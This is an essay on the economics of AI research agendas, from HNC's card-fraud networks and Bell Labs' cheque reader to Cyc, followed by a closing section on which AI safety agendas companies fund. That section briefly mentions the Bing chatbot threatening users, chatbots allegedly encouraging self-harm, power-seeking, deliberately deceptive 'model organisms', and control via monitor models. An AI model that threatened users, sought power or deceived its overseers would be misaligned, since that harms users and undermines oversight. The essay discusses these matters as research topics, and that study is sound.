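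According to Tech Monitor, Synaptics announced its first major product, a touchpad for controlling a computer's cursor, eight years after its founding. By then the company had spent $14 million, half from investors and half from contract work for other companies. Machines that verified cheques used its neural chips, but the company estimated that it was still a year away from finishing its handwriting recogniser.

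The touchpad had a grid of electrical lines under its surface. A finger changes the capacitance of the nearest lines (how much charge they hold), and the chip calculates the finger's position from the size of the change on each line. If lines 3, 4 and 5 give signals of 1, 3 and 2, the weighted average is (3 × 1 + 4 × 3 + 5 × 2) / 6, or about 4.2, so the finger is a little past line 4. Synaptics described the circuit as "neural-based". An artificial neuron also adds up weighted signals, but a touchpad doesn't need to learn anything. Its link to the retina and the cochlea was mostly the engineers' skill with analog chips.

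Computer makers could easily judge the touchpad. It cost less than $20 in large quantities, had no moving parts and did the job of a mouse or trackball. Like Symantec, Synaptics survived by leaving its founders' original agenda, and it went on to make its living from touchpads.

### Nestor's many small markets

Nestor stayed with neural networks and sold them for many uses, including reading handwriting, checking signatures, screening mortgage applications and classifying heartbeats. Few of these uses brought in much money. Nestor (1992) reported a loss of $1.81 million on revenue of $2.22 million for the year to June 1992, after a loss of $1.05 million on slightly higher revenue the year before. In August 1992 it raised $1.18 million from investors, enough to cover about eight months of losses at the fiscal 1992 rate.

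Most of Nestor's hopes depended on other companies' products. Fujitsu was putting its handwriting software into a palm-sized computer, and Westinghouse was using its character reader in machines that sorted mail. Nestor expected royalties if these products sold. DARPA was paying for the chip that became the Ni1000.

Accuracy was a problem in some of these markets. Nestor's program for handwritten Japanese could recognise about 2,500 characters with more than 92 percent accuracy. That was impressive for 1988, but a page of 500 characters could still contain up to 40 mistakes for somebody to find and correct, and the benefit to a customer depended on how long that took. Nestor also claimed that its mortgage program was more consistent than human underwriters, but greater consistency does not necessarily reduce losses on bad loans.

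Nestor also worked on detecting card fraud, the application that made HNC rich, and still competed with HNC in 2000. It later moved into traffic enforcement.

### HNC finds card fraud

Robert Hecht-Nielsen and Todd Gutschow became interested in neural networks while working at TRW, a large defence contractor, and founded HNC, short for Hecht-Nielsen Neurocomputer, in 1986. John Mutch, who later ran the company, told investors that they had received about $500,000 from Simon Ramo, one of TRW's founders, and then looked for commercial uses for the technology. He said that in 1992 they "stumbled upon the idea" of applying it to credit card fraud, according to a transcript filed by Fair, Isaac (2002).

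HNC had been in business for six years by then. It had sold circuit boards that made ordinary computers run neural networks faster and had done research for government agencies. It called the new product Falcon. Falcon's success allowed HNC to go public in 1995.

Before Falcon, card issuers relied mainly on closing an account once the customer reported a lost or stolen card. Some also used simple rules, such as flagging any account with more than a certain number of purchases in a day. These rules looked at only a few facts and treated them separately. HNC's 1992 patent application explains what it did instead. As Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues, in *Fraud detection using predictive modeling*, describe it, the method has two stages. HNC first trains the network:

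1. The software collects two years of past transactions, along with customer records and a list showing which accounts suffered fraud, and when.
2. It keeps all the accounts with fraud and a random sample of the others, because fraud is so rare that the network would otherwise see very little of it.
3. It converts the raw records into more useful variables. A single purchase reveals little, so the software also builds a profile that summarises how each customer has used the card.
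4. The network estimates the chance of fraud in each example, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

The trained network can then score new purchases:

1. The software combines the details of the purchase with the customer's profile and feeds them into the network.
2. The network produces a fraud score. The software adds reason codes, which show what contributed most to the score.
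3. If the score is above a cutoff, an analyst at the bank sees the account, its activity over the past week and six months, and the customer's telephone numbers.
4. The analyst decides what to do and records it. The software updates the customer's profile for next time.

The system also monitors its own accuracy and builds a new model when performance falls too far.

A network's hidden units, which sit between its inputs and its output, let it detect combinations of facts. For example, a unit might have two inputs, one that is 1 if a purchase is much larger than usual for the customer and one that is 1 if the shop is far from the customer's home. If both weights are 1 and the unit responds only to a total above 1.5, it responds to an unusually large purchase far from home, but not to a large one near home or an ordinary one far away. Training can find this rule without anyone writing it.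 Real networks combined many more variables, and their units' responses varied in strength instead of being all or nothing.

The bank chooses the cutoff by comparing costs. If catching a fraud saves $500 on average and checking a purchase costs $10, it pays to check whenever the chance of fraud is above 10 / 500, or 2 percent. The bank can't take this chance directly from the scores of a network trained on the sample in step 2. If HNC kept only one honest account in 50, for example, the ratio of fraud to honest use in the sample would be about 50 times the real ratio, and the scores would need correcting.

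Speed also mattered. The patent covers both scoring purchases immediately and scoring them later in batches, which can only prevent further losses. By 2002, Mutch said, Falcon covered more than 400 million cards and scored purchases before the bank approved them.

### Why fraud suited a neural network

Training requires many examples with known answers. HNC Software's *Form 10-K* (2001), its annual report for 2000, says that it often used hundreds of thousands to millions of them. Card issuers already had these examples, and their customers supplied most of the answers for nothing by complaining about charges they had not made. Nestor's markets were harder:

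| Task | Who supplies the right answer | How long it takes | What the buyer can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Cardholders who report false charges | Usually weeks | Money lost to fraud |
| Mortgage approval | Borrowers, by repaying or defaulting | Often years | Losses on the loans it approved, but not what rejected applicants would have done |
| Reading handwriting | People who transcribe samples | Soon, but at a cost | Errors and time spent correcting them |

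A bank could also test a fraud model before relying on it, by running it on last year's transactions with the outcomes hidden and checking how much fraud it would have caught and how many honest customers it would have wrongly flagged. Buyers of PlanPower, an expert system for financial planners, had no comparable way to measure the value of better advice.

Companies that processed card payments for banks paid HNC monthly fees for Falcon, based on the number of transactions. In 2001, about 71 percent of HNC's revenue came from recurring charges, most of which depended on how many transactions its customers handled. So HNC, unlike the sellers of expert-system shells, earned more as customers used its product more.

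Fraud changes as criminals adapt, so Falcon needed upkeep just as XCON did. HNC included model updates in most of its licences and used data from its customers to make them. Falcon was easier to maintain than a large set of rules because retraining could adjust thousands of weights at once, without anyone having to work out how each change affected the rest. HNC could also spread the cost of an update over many banks, whereas DEC had paid for all of XCON's changes itself.

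The data probably protected HNC from competitors too. In its annual report, HNC counted nine of the ten largest American card issuers as customers and listed access to "unique proprietary databases" among the factors that decided who won business. Nestor also had transactions to train on, but from fewer banks. Working on a measurable problem therefore did not guarantee a company's success.

According to KDnuggets' *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* (2014), developers who began modelling online shopping fraud in 1999 had few online purchases to learn from. They had to develop methods for sparse data, including models that adjusted themselves while in use.

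Even so, Falcon was not easy to sell. HNC told shareholders that a sale could take from 60 days to 18 months. Customers complained to Mutch that installing Falcon and getting it to work well had taken two years. Only about 13 percent of HNC's customers had bought a second product.

### How much did Falcon save?

Mutch told analysts that Falcon had "largely been credited" with reducing credit card fraud from 25 basis points (0.25%) to 6 (0.06%), according to another transcript from Fair, Isaac (2002). On $100 billion of spending, that would cut fraud from $250 million to $60 million.

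He was promoting HNC's merger with Fair, Isaac and Company at the time, and he didn't date the two figures or name the people who credited Falcon. Card companies also introduced other defences in the 1990s, such as security codes on the magnetic stripe. And a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean less fraud. If card spending had grown a little more than fourfold while criminals stole the same $250 million each year, the rate would still have fallen from 25 basis points to 6.

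Comparing banks that used Falcon with similar banks that didn't, over the same years, would give a better answer, but few were left to compare once nearly all the large American issuers had bought it. The purchases are better evidence than Mutch's figure, because these banks knew their own losses and went on paying. The same customers who complained about the two-year installation also told Mutch that Falcon had reduced their losses and given them a good return, which supports him a little. None of this shows how much of the fall was due to Falcon, and the true share could be well below what Mutch implied.

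HNC's survival depended less on the industry-wide figure than on what each bank saw in its own accounts. A bank with $10 billion of annual card spending would save $1 million a year if its fraud losses fell by one basis point of that spending. It could compare that saving with HNC's fees without an opinion about neural networks.

### What the profits paid for

After Falcon succeeded, HNC spent heavily on what its accounts classified as research and development. In the first quarter of 1995, just before it went public, the company spent $909,000, or 18 percent of revenue. In the first quarter of 1996 it spent $1.59 million, about 20 percent, according to HNC Software (1996). Annual spending had reached $32.7 million by 1998 and $75.5 million by 2000.

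Most of HNC Software's research was probably product development. The company told shareholders that its research was meant to maintain its technology, improve existing products and develop new ones. It also used its shares to buy companies in retail, insurance and telecommunications, whose products needed engineers too. By 1998 it was selling programs for mortgage lending, bankruptcy prediction and managing shops' merchandise.

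HNC also broadened its methods. By 1999 it described its products as a combination of neural networks, customer profiles and traditional statistics. Its annual report for 2000 added rules written by experts and "context vectors", which represent words and documents as lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are related. HNC's cheque-fraud product combined a neural network with expert rules. The company, which had been founded on neural networks, then bought Blaze, a rules program descended from Neuron Data's expert-system shell and one of the best-known survivors of the rival expert-systems approach.

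This was sensible, and HNC had left room for it from the beginning. The 1992 patent uses a neural network as its main example but allows any kind of predictive model. Banks were paying for lower losses, so if a rule or an ordinary statistical formula reduced them more cheaply, HNC had every reason to use it. Measurable savings put pressure on a company to keep whatever works for the task, which protects a research agenda only while its methods remain the best choice.

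HNC did pay for some work in the spirit of its founders, including Cortronics, a project that tried to model parts of the brain's cortex to recognise patterns in text, speech and vision. DARPA funded it first, and HNC later took over the whole cost. HNC reported that its government research contracts had not led to products that brought in near-term revenue, but it continued Cortronics anyway, which suggests that a profitable company can protect long-term research for a time. However, the annual report doesn't give the project's budget, and Cortronics can't have been typical of a research department that mainly served banks and insurers.

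The merger with Fair, Isaac put HNC inside a company best known for credit scores. Fenwick & West, HNC's lawyers, valued the deal at about $810 million and said HNC's shareholders would receive about 35 percent of the combined company's stock. Before the merger, HNC's managers presented plans to build all their products on one shared platform. HNC's chief financial officer, Ken Saunders, expected research and development spending to fall by a couple of percentage points as a share of revenue.

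### Could the money have bought more?

It would be unfair to blame HNC for not developing modern AI. The introduction to Popular Science's reprint argues that the missing ingredient in 1989 was data, which became plentiful only as the internet grew. Computing power was at least as serious a limit.

A rough calculation shows how much less computing fraud detection needed than a harder problem such as image recognition. Training takes about three operations per weight for each example, one to produce the answer and two to work out the correction. A hypothetical fraud network with 10,000 weights, trained 50 times over on a million transactions, would need 1.5 trillion operations. At the 10 million operations a second that DARPA's panels estimated, that would take less than two days. The network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest had about 60 million weights, and its developers trained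 it about 90 times over on 1.2 million images. By the same method, this would have taken more than 60 years on the machines of 1988. The actual time would have been several times longer, because that network used many of its weights repeatedly on each image.

This supports the objection for vision and probably for speech. No bank would have paid for decades of computing, and HNC could not have. Faster computers narrowed the gap during the 1990s, but $75.5 million a year would not have closed it by 2000. The calculation also explains why fraud was such a good choice, since it was one of the few valuable problems that a small network could handle.

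The objection is weaker for research that didn't need large machines, such as how to train networks with more layers or why some networks generalise better than others. HNC could afford that kind of work by the late 1990s, but its customers had little reason to ask for it, because a better theory of learning was worth paying for only if it helped catch more fraud.

HNC also kept secret much of what it did learn. The patent made the general method public, but the company protected its software as trade secrets and described its profiling techniques as proprietary. The transaction records belonged to banks that could not publish them. A university researcher could read an outline of how Falcon worked but couldn't repeat HNC's experiments or test a new kind of network on the same data.

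## How agendas outlived their companies

HNC's profits paid for better fraud detection, but most of the neural-network research that led to modern AI happened in places that didn't need to sell it. Neural networks went out of fashion again in the late 1990s, and a few groups kept working on them for roughly fifteen more years before large companies wanted the results.

### Research without customers

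A professor with a permanent post can pursue an unpopular idea for decades, because their salary doesn't depend on its popularity. Haigh wrote in Communications of the ACM that he had seen no evidence of AI courses disappearing after the 1980s boom, or of established AI professors leaving in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which left fewer places for doctoral students and young researchers, whom a professor's permanent post does less to protect.

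Long-term grants can keep a research group together, and so can a large company that earns enough elsewhere to ignore the cost. Publishing papers and sharing code is the cheapest way to preserve the work, but it succeeds only if somebody picks them up. Paul Werbos developed a method much like back-propagation in the 1970s. Olazaran (1991) reports in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that Werbos met strong resistance when he tried to apply it to neural networks and was too isolated to overcome it. The version that people adopted came out in 1986.

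An agenda's chance of surviving depends on how many groups pursue it as well as how likely each group is to close. If a group has a 10 percent chance of closing each year, its chance of lasting the 26 years from 1986 to 2012 is 0.9^26, or about 6 percent. With four such groups, the chance that at least one lasts is 23 percent. If the yearly risk is only 3 percent, those chances rise to 45 percent for one group and 91 percent for four. These yearly risks are invented, and the calculation assumes that the groups close independently. A change of fashion that hit all of them at once would lower the chance that any survived.

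### Money and argument in the perceptron controversy

Neural networks had already lost their funding once, in the 1960s. Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of the people involved, found that funding and scientific argument had affected each other from the start. The usual explanation for the loss is that Minsky and Papert's 1969 book proved the approach couldn't work, but Papert later wrote in *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert) that this history sounded like a fairy tale.

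Funding was one reason Minsky and Papert wrote *Perceptrons*. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural-network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" and seemed to be getting nowhere. Papert admitted in 1988 that he and Minsky had been motivated partly by seeing funding go to work they considered misleading.

Two of the three main neural-network groups had left the field before the book came out. The one at Stanford Research Institute ran out of money in 1966 and moved to a robot project that used symbolic AI. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University applied its learning method to antennas and telephone lines. Frank Rosenblatt led the third group. An official at the Office of Naval Research, his main sponsor, said it had $40,000 or $50,000 to give, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. A colleague at Cornell remembered Rosenblatt having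 much larger grants, which "melted like summer snow" once Congress demanded military relevance.

The proofs in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* covered only single-layer networks. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that work on networks with more layers would be sterile. David Block, who worked with Rosenblatt, pointed this out in a 1970 review, but most readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks as a whole. Rosenblatt needed results from larger networks to answer it, but he couldn't get the money to produce them. Meanwhile, with ARPA's grants, symbolic AI researchers got the computers and successes that made their criticism of neural networks persuasive. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) attributes the official verdict to the rise of symbolic AI, including its system for allocating resources.

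He assumes that technical superiority can't explain who wins a controversy, because the controversy decides which side counts as superior. This stops him from repeating the winners' story, but it also means he can't test whether neural networks lost because they didn't yet work. His own evidence suggests that this was part of the reason. All three groups had tried and failed to find a good way to train several layers. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt for the Navy and liked his work, thought a large machine would have been pointless at the time.

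During the 1970s the remaining researchers, a relatively large share of them in Europe, worked mostly in neuroscience and psychology, where nobody expected them to build intelligent machines. The Office of Naval Research and a private foundation, the System Development Foundation, funded the San Diego group that did much to start the revival, before anyone knew whether the group's work would succeed. Good results then attracted people and money. One survey that Olazaran cites found that the field grew from 200 researchers to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. At a 1986 conference in Utah, nobody recognised Widrow when a speaker said that Widrow had done the same thing in 1963, so he raised his hand and introduced himself.

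### The cheque reader at Bell Labs

Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, was the best example of a rich company's laboratory. During the Cold War, AT&T's telephone monopoly "paid the bills" for basic research there, as The Star-Ledger put it. AT&T lost the monopoly in 1984 but kept the laboratory. In 1985 the laboratory set up a department for neural networks and related methods, and Yann LeCun joined the department in 1988.

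The US Postal Service wanted machines to read handwritten postal codes and supplied training examples. LeCun's solution was a convolutional network. Each unit in its first layer takes input from a small square of the image, and all the units that detect the same kind of stroke share one set of weights. A 5-by-5-pixel square fits into a 32-by-32 image in 28 × 28 = 784 positions. Detecting one kind of stroke anywhere in the image would require 19,600 weights if each position had its own set, but sharing reduces this to 25, so the network can learn from far fewer examples.

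AT&T patented the idea and in 1991 bought NCR, which made machines that photographed and sorted cheques for banks. People still had to type in the amounts. In an account preserved in flyingpenguin's *ConvNets Patent by AT&T Bell Labs*, LeCun describes how the researchers worked with a development group to automate this. NCR put the reader into its machines in the mid-1990s, and at one point these processed 10 to 20 percent of all cheques in the United States, according to Fortune (2025). As with card fraud detection, the gain was measurable, because each amount the machine read was one nobody had to type. The reader was also easier to keep current than a fraud detector, because people don't change their handwriting to evade it.

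The research behind the cheque reader ended even though the product succeeded. AT&T announced in 1995 that it would split into three companies, which Dowdy's *AT&T wires up brand new systems company* lists as AT&T, NCR and the equipment maker Lucent. LeCun recalled that the researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers who had built the reader went to Lucent, and the patents went to NCR, where nobody knew what a convolutional network was. NCR now earned the money from the reader, so AT&T had no commercial reason to keep funding the researchers who might have improved it. Those researchers also no longer had the right to use their own invention.

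LeCun became head of a department at AT&T's new laboratory and set aside his work on neural networks from 1996 to 2002, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*. He worked on compressing scanned documents instead. By then many researchers preferred support vector machines, a learning method with a clearer mathematical basis, which had come from the same group at Bell Labs.

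Most of the nine department members in a photograph from early 2002 left soon after it was taken. LeCun reports in *Image Processing Research Dept at AT&T Labs Research* that by 2006 four of the nine were together at the Japanese company NEC's laboratory in Princeton, and others had moved to universities. LeCun himself went to NEC and then, in 2003, to New York University, where he resumed work on convolutional networks. The patents expired in 2007.

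### Canada, ImageNet and Google

Geoffrey Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that gets much of its money from governments, helped bring him there with a fellowship that left him free to do research.

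In 2004 CIFAR started a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, with Hinton as its director. LeCun joined, as did Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, who had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. The members' universities paid their salaries, and CIFAR paid a much smaller amount for regular meetings and some research. The programme gave scattered researchers with an unpopular interest a reason to compare results. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train deep networks (those with many layers) one layer at a time. Researchers later found that this method was mostly unnecessary, but it had persuaded more of them that deep networks were worth another try.

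Large companies noticed the work before the public did. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a summer at Microsoft applying neural networks to speech recognition, and within months they matched a system the company had spent over a decade developing. Another student took the method to Google, which put it into Android phones.

A result in the 2012 ImageNet contest convinced nearly everyone. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had collected millions of photographs and paid people online to label them. Contestants' programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's top five guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, which they had trained on two graphics cards for five to six days. It was wrong 15.3 percent of the time, and the runner-up 26.2 percent. Krizhevsky published the code,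 so other groups could reproduce the result and build on it.

The three then set up a company, DNNresearch, which had no products and no other staff. They auctioned it, and Google, Microsoft, the Chinese search company Baidu and the London start-up DeepMind bid. Google won and completed the purchase in March 2013. The journalist Cade Metz later reported the price as $44 million, or nearly $15 million a person. The method and the code were public, so Google was mainly paying for the three people's experience in a field where very few people were trained. In December 2013 Facebook hired LeCun to run its new AI laboratory.

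Neural networks would probably have returned without CIFAR, though perhaps more slowly and with different people in charge. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, also kept developing them outside CIFAR's programme, and won an image-recognition contest with graphics cards a year before the Toronto team did. The universities mattered more, because they employed nearly all of these researchers in the lean years.

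### Cyc and the limits of patience

Cyc shows the uses and limits of patient funding. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 because every expert system began with no general knowledge. He wanted to write down the facts that are so widely known that books don't state them. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter while half a table is not a table. He hoped that millions of these facts would cut the cost of building a new expert system to a tenth or even a hundredth, and that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading.

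Cyc's first funder was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium that American companies formed out of fear of Japan's Fifth Generation Project. Lenat told the Computer History Museum that about 20 companies each paid $2 to $3 million a year. That gave MCC $40 to $50 million a year for all its projects, including Cyc. Cyc's managers had to report only once or twice a year. By the mid-1990s the member companies worried less about Japan and more about their own shareholders, and Cyc became an independent company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994.

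Cycorp then supported itself through contracts. In 2005 it had 54 employees and got about half its revenue from the US government, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005). Much of the rest came from companies that wanted to search several databases with one query. Cycorp was profitable and had no debt, and its employees owned all the shares, so no outside investor could make it abandon Cyc. But relying on contracts slowed Cyc's development. Lenat estimated that only about half of the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

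Lenat was still optimistic in 2016, when MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, estimates that the project took 2,000 person-years and cost $200 million in total, or almost $7 per assertion. Liu concludes that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. The company survived by selling fairly ordinary data services.

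Language models have since learned a great deal of common sense from text, although Lenat had good reason to think such facts were too obvious for anyone to print. Cyc's backers were at least as patient as those of neural networks, and its income was more secure than that of most academic groups. Its funding explains why it lasted, but a lack of funding can't explain why it didn't work.

### The Bitter Lesson

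Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, offered an explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power eventually far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge.

Sutton says AI researchers usually plan for the computing power they have, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what they know about the problem. This helps at first and is satisfying to do. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a method that can use more of it overtakes the hand-built one, which has often become too complicated to benefit. He thinks the two kinds of method that can keep using more computing are search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning. His examples of this pattern are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The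 lesson is bitter because the losing researchers had put their own understanding into their programs.

This explains several things that funding does not. Symbolic AI received most of ARPA's money for decades and still lost to a method that was funded by small grants for much of that time. The theory also fits the timing, since training the ImageNet network would have taken decades on the computers of 1988. And it fits Cyc, because people had to write Cyc's knowledge by hand, and cheaper computers did little to reduce that main cost.

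But someone has to pay for the computing. In Sutton's own example of speech recognition, IBM paid. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that IBM took up speech research in the 1970s because it wanted a new market for its mainframes. A method that needed enormous amounts of computing appealed to a company that sold computers. Fred Jelinek's group there trained statistical models instead of writing rules of grammar, and much of its text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had typed up for an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could recognise 5,000 words, but a mainframe needed all night to process one sentence. Few other funders would have wanted such a product. Neural networks later benefited in a similar way from the market for computer games.

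Sutton's account also starts from the methods that won. He gives no date for "in the end", so people can always claim that a method that uses a lot of computing and has not won yet will win later. Genetic algorithms, which breed better solutions by recombining the best of a large set, are general and can use almost any amount of computing. They were fashionable in the 1990s, but neural networks became the basis of modern AI. A funder in 1995 who fully believed the Bitter Lesson would still have had to choose between the two. The line between human knowledge and learning is also blurry. A convolutional network has one piece of human knowledge built in, that a stroke is the same stroke wherever it appears, and without it LeCun could not have trained a useful network on the computers of 1989.

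The largest gap is between a method's invention and the arrival of the computing power it needs. If every group had given up on neural networks in 2000, cheap graphics processors alone would not have revived them. Somebody would probably have rediscovered back-propagation, as had happened before, but the field would have lost its experience of getting large networks to train. Computing power therefore helps to explain which methods won, but only among those that funding had helped to keep alive.

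### Five questions about the historical cases

Five questions cover most of the pressures in these histories:

1. Does the product keep its lead over a cheaper general-purpose alternative?
2. Does it have more than one payer?
3. What does it cost to keep current?
4. Can the buyer measure the gain, and can the seller collect part of it?
5. Does the agenda have a non-commercial home?

The table leaves out XCON, because its owner, DEC, lived off selling computers.

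| Case | 1. Lead | 2. Payers | 3. Upkeep | 4. Gain | 5. Other home | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp machines (Symbolics) | Lost | Several, many of them dependent on the AI boom | High: new processors | Hard to measure | Weak once the engineers had left MIT | Both failed |
| Neural-network chips (Intel, Nestor) | Lost | Few | High: new chips | Measurable, but often small for a whole program | Universities | Companies survived and dropped the agenda |
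| Massively parallel computers (Thinking Machines) | Lost to machines with workstation processors | Mainly DARPA | High: new machines | Measurable speed, but subsidies hid what buyers would pay | Universities and government laboratories | Company failed, agenda survived |
| Expert-system shells (Teknowledge, IntelliCorp) | Small over ordinary programming | A few large clients, or investors | High, mostly for customers | Sometimes measured, seldom shared | Universities and NASA | Teknowledge: both failed. IntelliCorp: company survived and dropped the agenda |
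| Analog neural chips (Synaptics) | Never established | Investors and contract clients | High | Clear only for touchpads | Universities | Company survived and dropped the agenda |
| Card-fraud detection (HNC) | Kept | Many banks | Moderate, shared among customers | Measured and shared | Universities, for neural networks in general | Both survived, with a narrower agenda |
| Cheque reader (Bell Labs) | Kept over human typists | AT&T alone | Low | Measured, but NCR collected it after 1996 | Universities | Company survived and dropped the agenda, which universities continued |
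| Common-sense knowledge (Cyc) | Lost to systems that learn | About 20 companies, then contracts | High: written by hand | Hard to measure | None | Both survived, without reaching the goal |

Eight cases are too few to tell which question matters most. Even with yes-or-no answers, five questions would allow 32 combinations, most of which never occurred. HNC is the only case with favourable answers to all five, so its success could be due to any of them or to good management. Cyc has poor answers to four of the five and is still in business. Almost every agenda had some home in a university, including those that faded, so having one isn't enough for an agenda to survive. But without one, neural networks would have had a much harder time after 1996.

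DARPA's spending and the collapse of the 1980s boom affected most of the eight cases at once, so they amount to fewer than eight independent tests. The outcomes also depend on how broadly one defines each agenda. The questions came from these same histories, with the outcomes already known, so their fit is unsurprising. Testing the questions would require cases that weren't used to choose them, including agendas that ended too early to leave a record.

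## Who pays for AI safety research, and what they get for it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, employ many of the researchers who work on safety agendas. These agendas aim to prevent serious harm from misuse, error or AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended. The researchers rarely have a product of their own to sell, so they depend on a parent company, as the neural-network group at Bell Labs did, and that company has to see some return.

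### Why a company would pay

The most direct return is a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference training, teaches a model from people's judgements of which answers are better. It began as a safety technique and also made chatbots much more helpful. The same motive discourages research on power-seeking, the tendency of a system to gather money or influence because they help with almost any goal. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of a program that manages a supply chain. The program has to plan and persist, and research that restrains power-seeking might weaken those abilities.

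Companies also want to avoid scandals and lawsuits. Microsoft's reputation suffered in 2023 when its Bing chatbot threatened users. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that families have since sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives to harm themselves. Such cases give companies a reason to fund research on robustness, which means keeping a model's behaviour acceptable when the input is unusual or hostile. But fear of lawsuits can discourage research on "model organisms of misalignment", models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous to study them. A court may later find a company negligent if it ignored a danger that its own experiments revealed.

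Cautious customers also pay for safety research. A hospital needs a system that reports its best assessment even if the doctor hoped for a different one, so research on honesty can open a new market. Hospitals have little reason to care about debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a person judges between them, because it is too far from use in a product.

Legal duties mainly support safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or tendencies. Laws in California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to review their safety frameworks every year and publish reports, and European rules also call for testing. The law does much less for "safety by design", the attempt to build new kinds of AI whose safety could be proved mathematically, because legislators can hardly require a method that doesn't exist yet.

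Safety research can also help a company recruit. Few customers notice progress in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, but skilled researchers do. Recruitment is a weaker motive for funding defences that a company keeps secret from attackers, because applicants can't read about them.

A company's release rules can create demand for research. OpenAI's rules require safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model with strong hacking abilities. One suggested safeguard is a second model that monitors the first. This is a reason to fund "control", research on preventing harm from a model even if it has bad goals. Anthropic's main policy leaves out harmful manipulation, so it creates no demand for research on it, although a separate framework the company wrote for regulators does cover the subject.

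Companies can also rewrite these rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if it neared a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that governments had not yet created a lasting alternative.

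Finally, leaders may pay for safety research because they believe in it. Anthropic's researchers pioneered model organisms despite the legal risk and the lack of an obvious product. But conviction can narrow research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that concern about future catastrophes, together with commercial motives, has drawn companies away from studying the everyday effects of their products. They found only six company papers on topics such as persuasion and flattery from January 2020 to March 2025, and none on addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

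### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues wanted to know which safety agendas companies would fund, so that governments and foundations could avoid duplicating them. They collected papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published from January 2022 to July 2024. They included a paper if the company's website linked to it or its first author worked there, and if it could help developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They searched a preprint server for keywords in titles, read the titles and abstracts, and put each of the resulting 80 papers in the category that fitted it best.

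They then considered three incentives for each category: reputation, regulation and usefulness. They argued each case from published work instead of giving scores. They left out the values of leaders and staff because these were hard to translate into a choice between agendas and might matter less as the amount of money at stake grew.

The table summarizes their judgements. "Unlearning" means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and "multi-agent safety" concerns harm from AI systems interacting with each other.

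| Approach | Papers | Main incentive for companies | Expected company effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | More helpful products | Stays high |
| Interpretability | 19 | Recruitment and possible rules on explaining decisions | Stays high |
| Robustness | 10 | Use in high-stakes work | Stays high |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Legal duties | Stays high |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Weak until systems show the problem | Some growth |
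| Honest AI | 3 | More reliable products | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | None in the near term | Lags |
| Unlearning | 2 | Privacy law and fewer embarrassing leaks | Some growth |
| Model organisms | 1 | Weak, with legal risks | Lags |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Products that work well together, but unclear blame for failures | Lags |
| Control | 0 | Wider use of models that might be misaligned | Some growth |

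The first four approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers, or 86 percent. Delaney and colleagues thought the three lagging areas might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists or universities.

The forecast for control is the least obvious. Control had no papers and little support from any of the three incentives, yet the study predicted that companies would take it up if outside researchers showed that it worked. In the comments on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked why control wasn't on the list of lagging areas. The study's only answer was that nothing about control seemed to conflict with companies' interests.

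In the same discussion, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind said the search had missed about half of his company's interpretability work from the period. Oscar Delaney replied that the missing papers had not met the search criteria, and that adding them afterwards would be unfair to the other companies. The count of zero for multi-agent safety is also partly due to the method, since DeepMind had published relevant papers whose titles lacked the keywords. The largest category was broad, and Conmy thought it included almost any paper on later-stage training that mentioned alignment.

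The counts therefore only roughly measure what companies published, and they are a worse measure of what companies spent. For example, companies have good reason to keep some robustness research secret, because attackers could learn from it. A paper can also represent anything from two weeks of one person's work to a year of a whole team's.

### What later counts add

Future of Life Institute has kept a longer-running count of company papers relevant to extreme risks, extending a list that Zach Stein-Perlman began. Its criteria differ from those of Delaney and colleagues, so the totals aren't comparable, but the list shows the trend:

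| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
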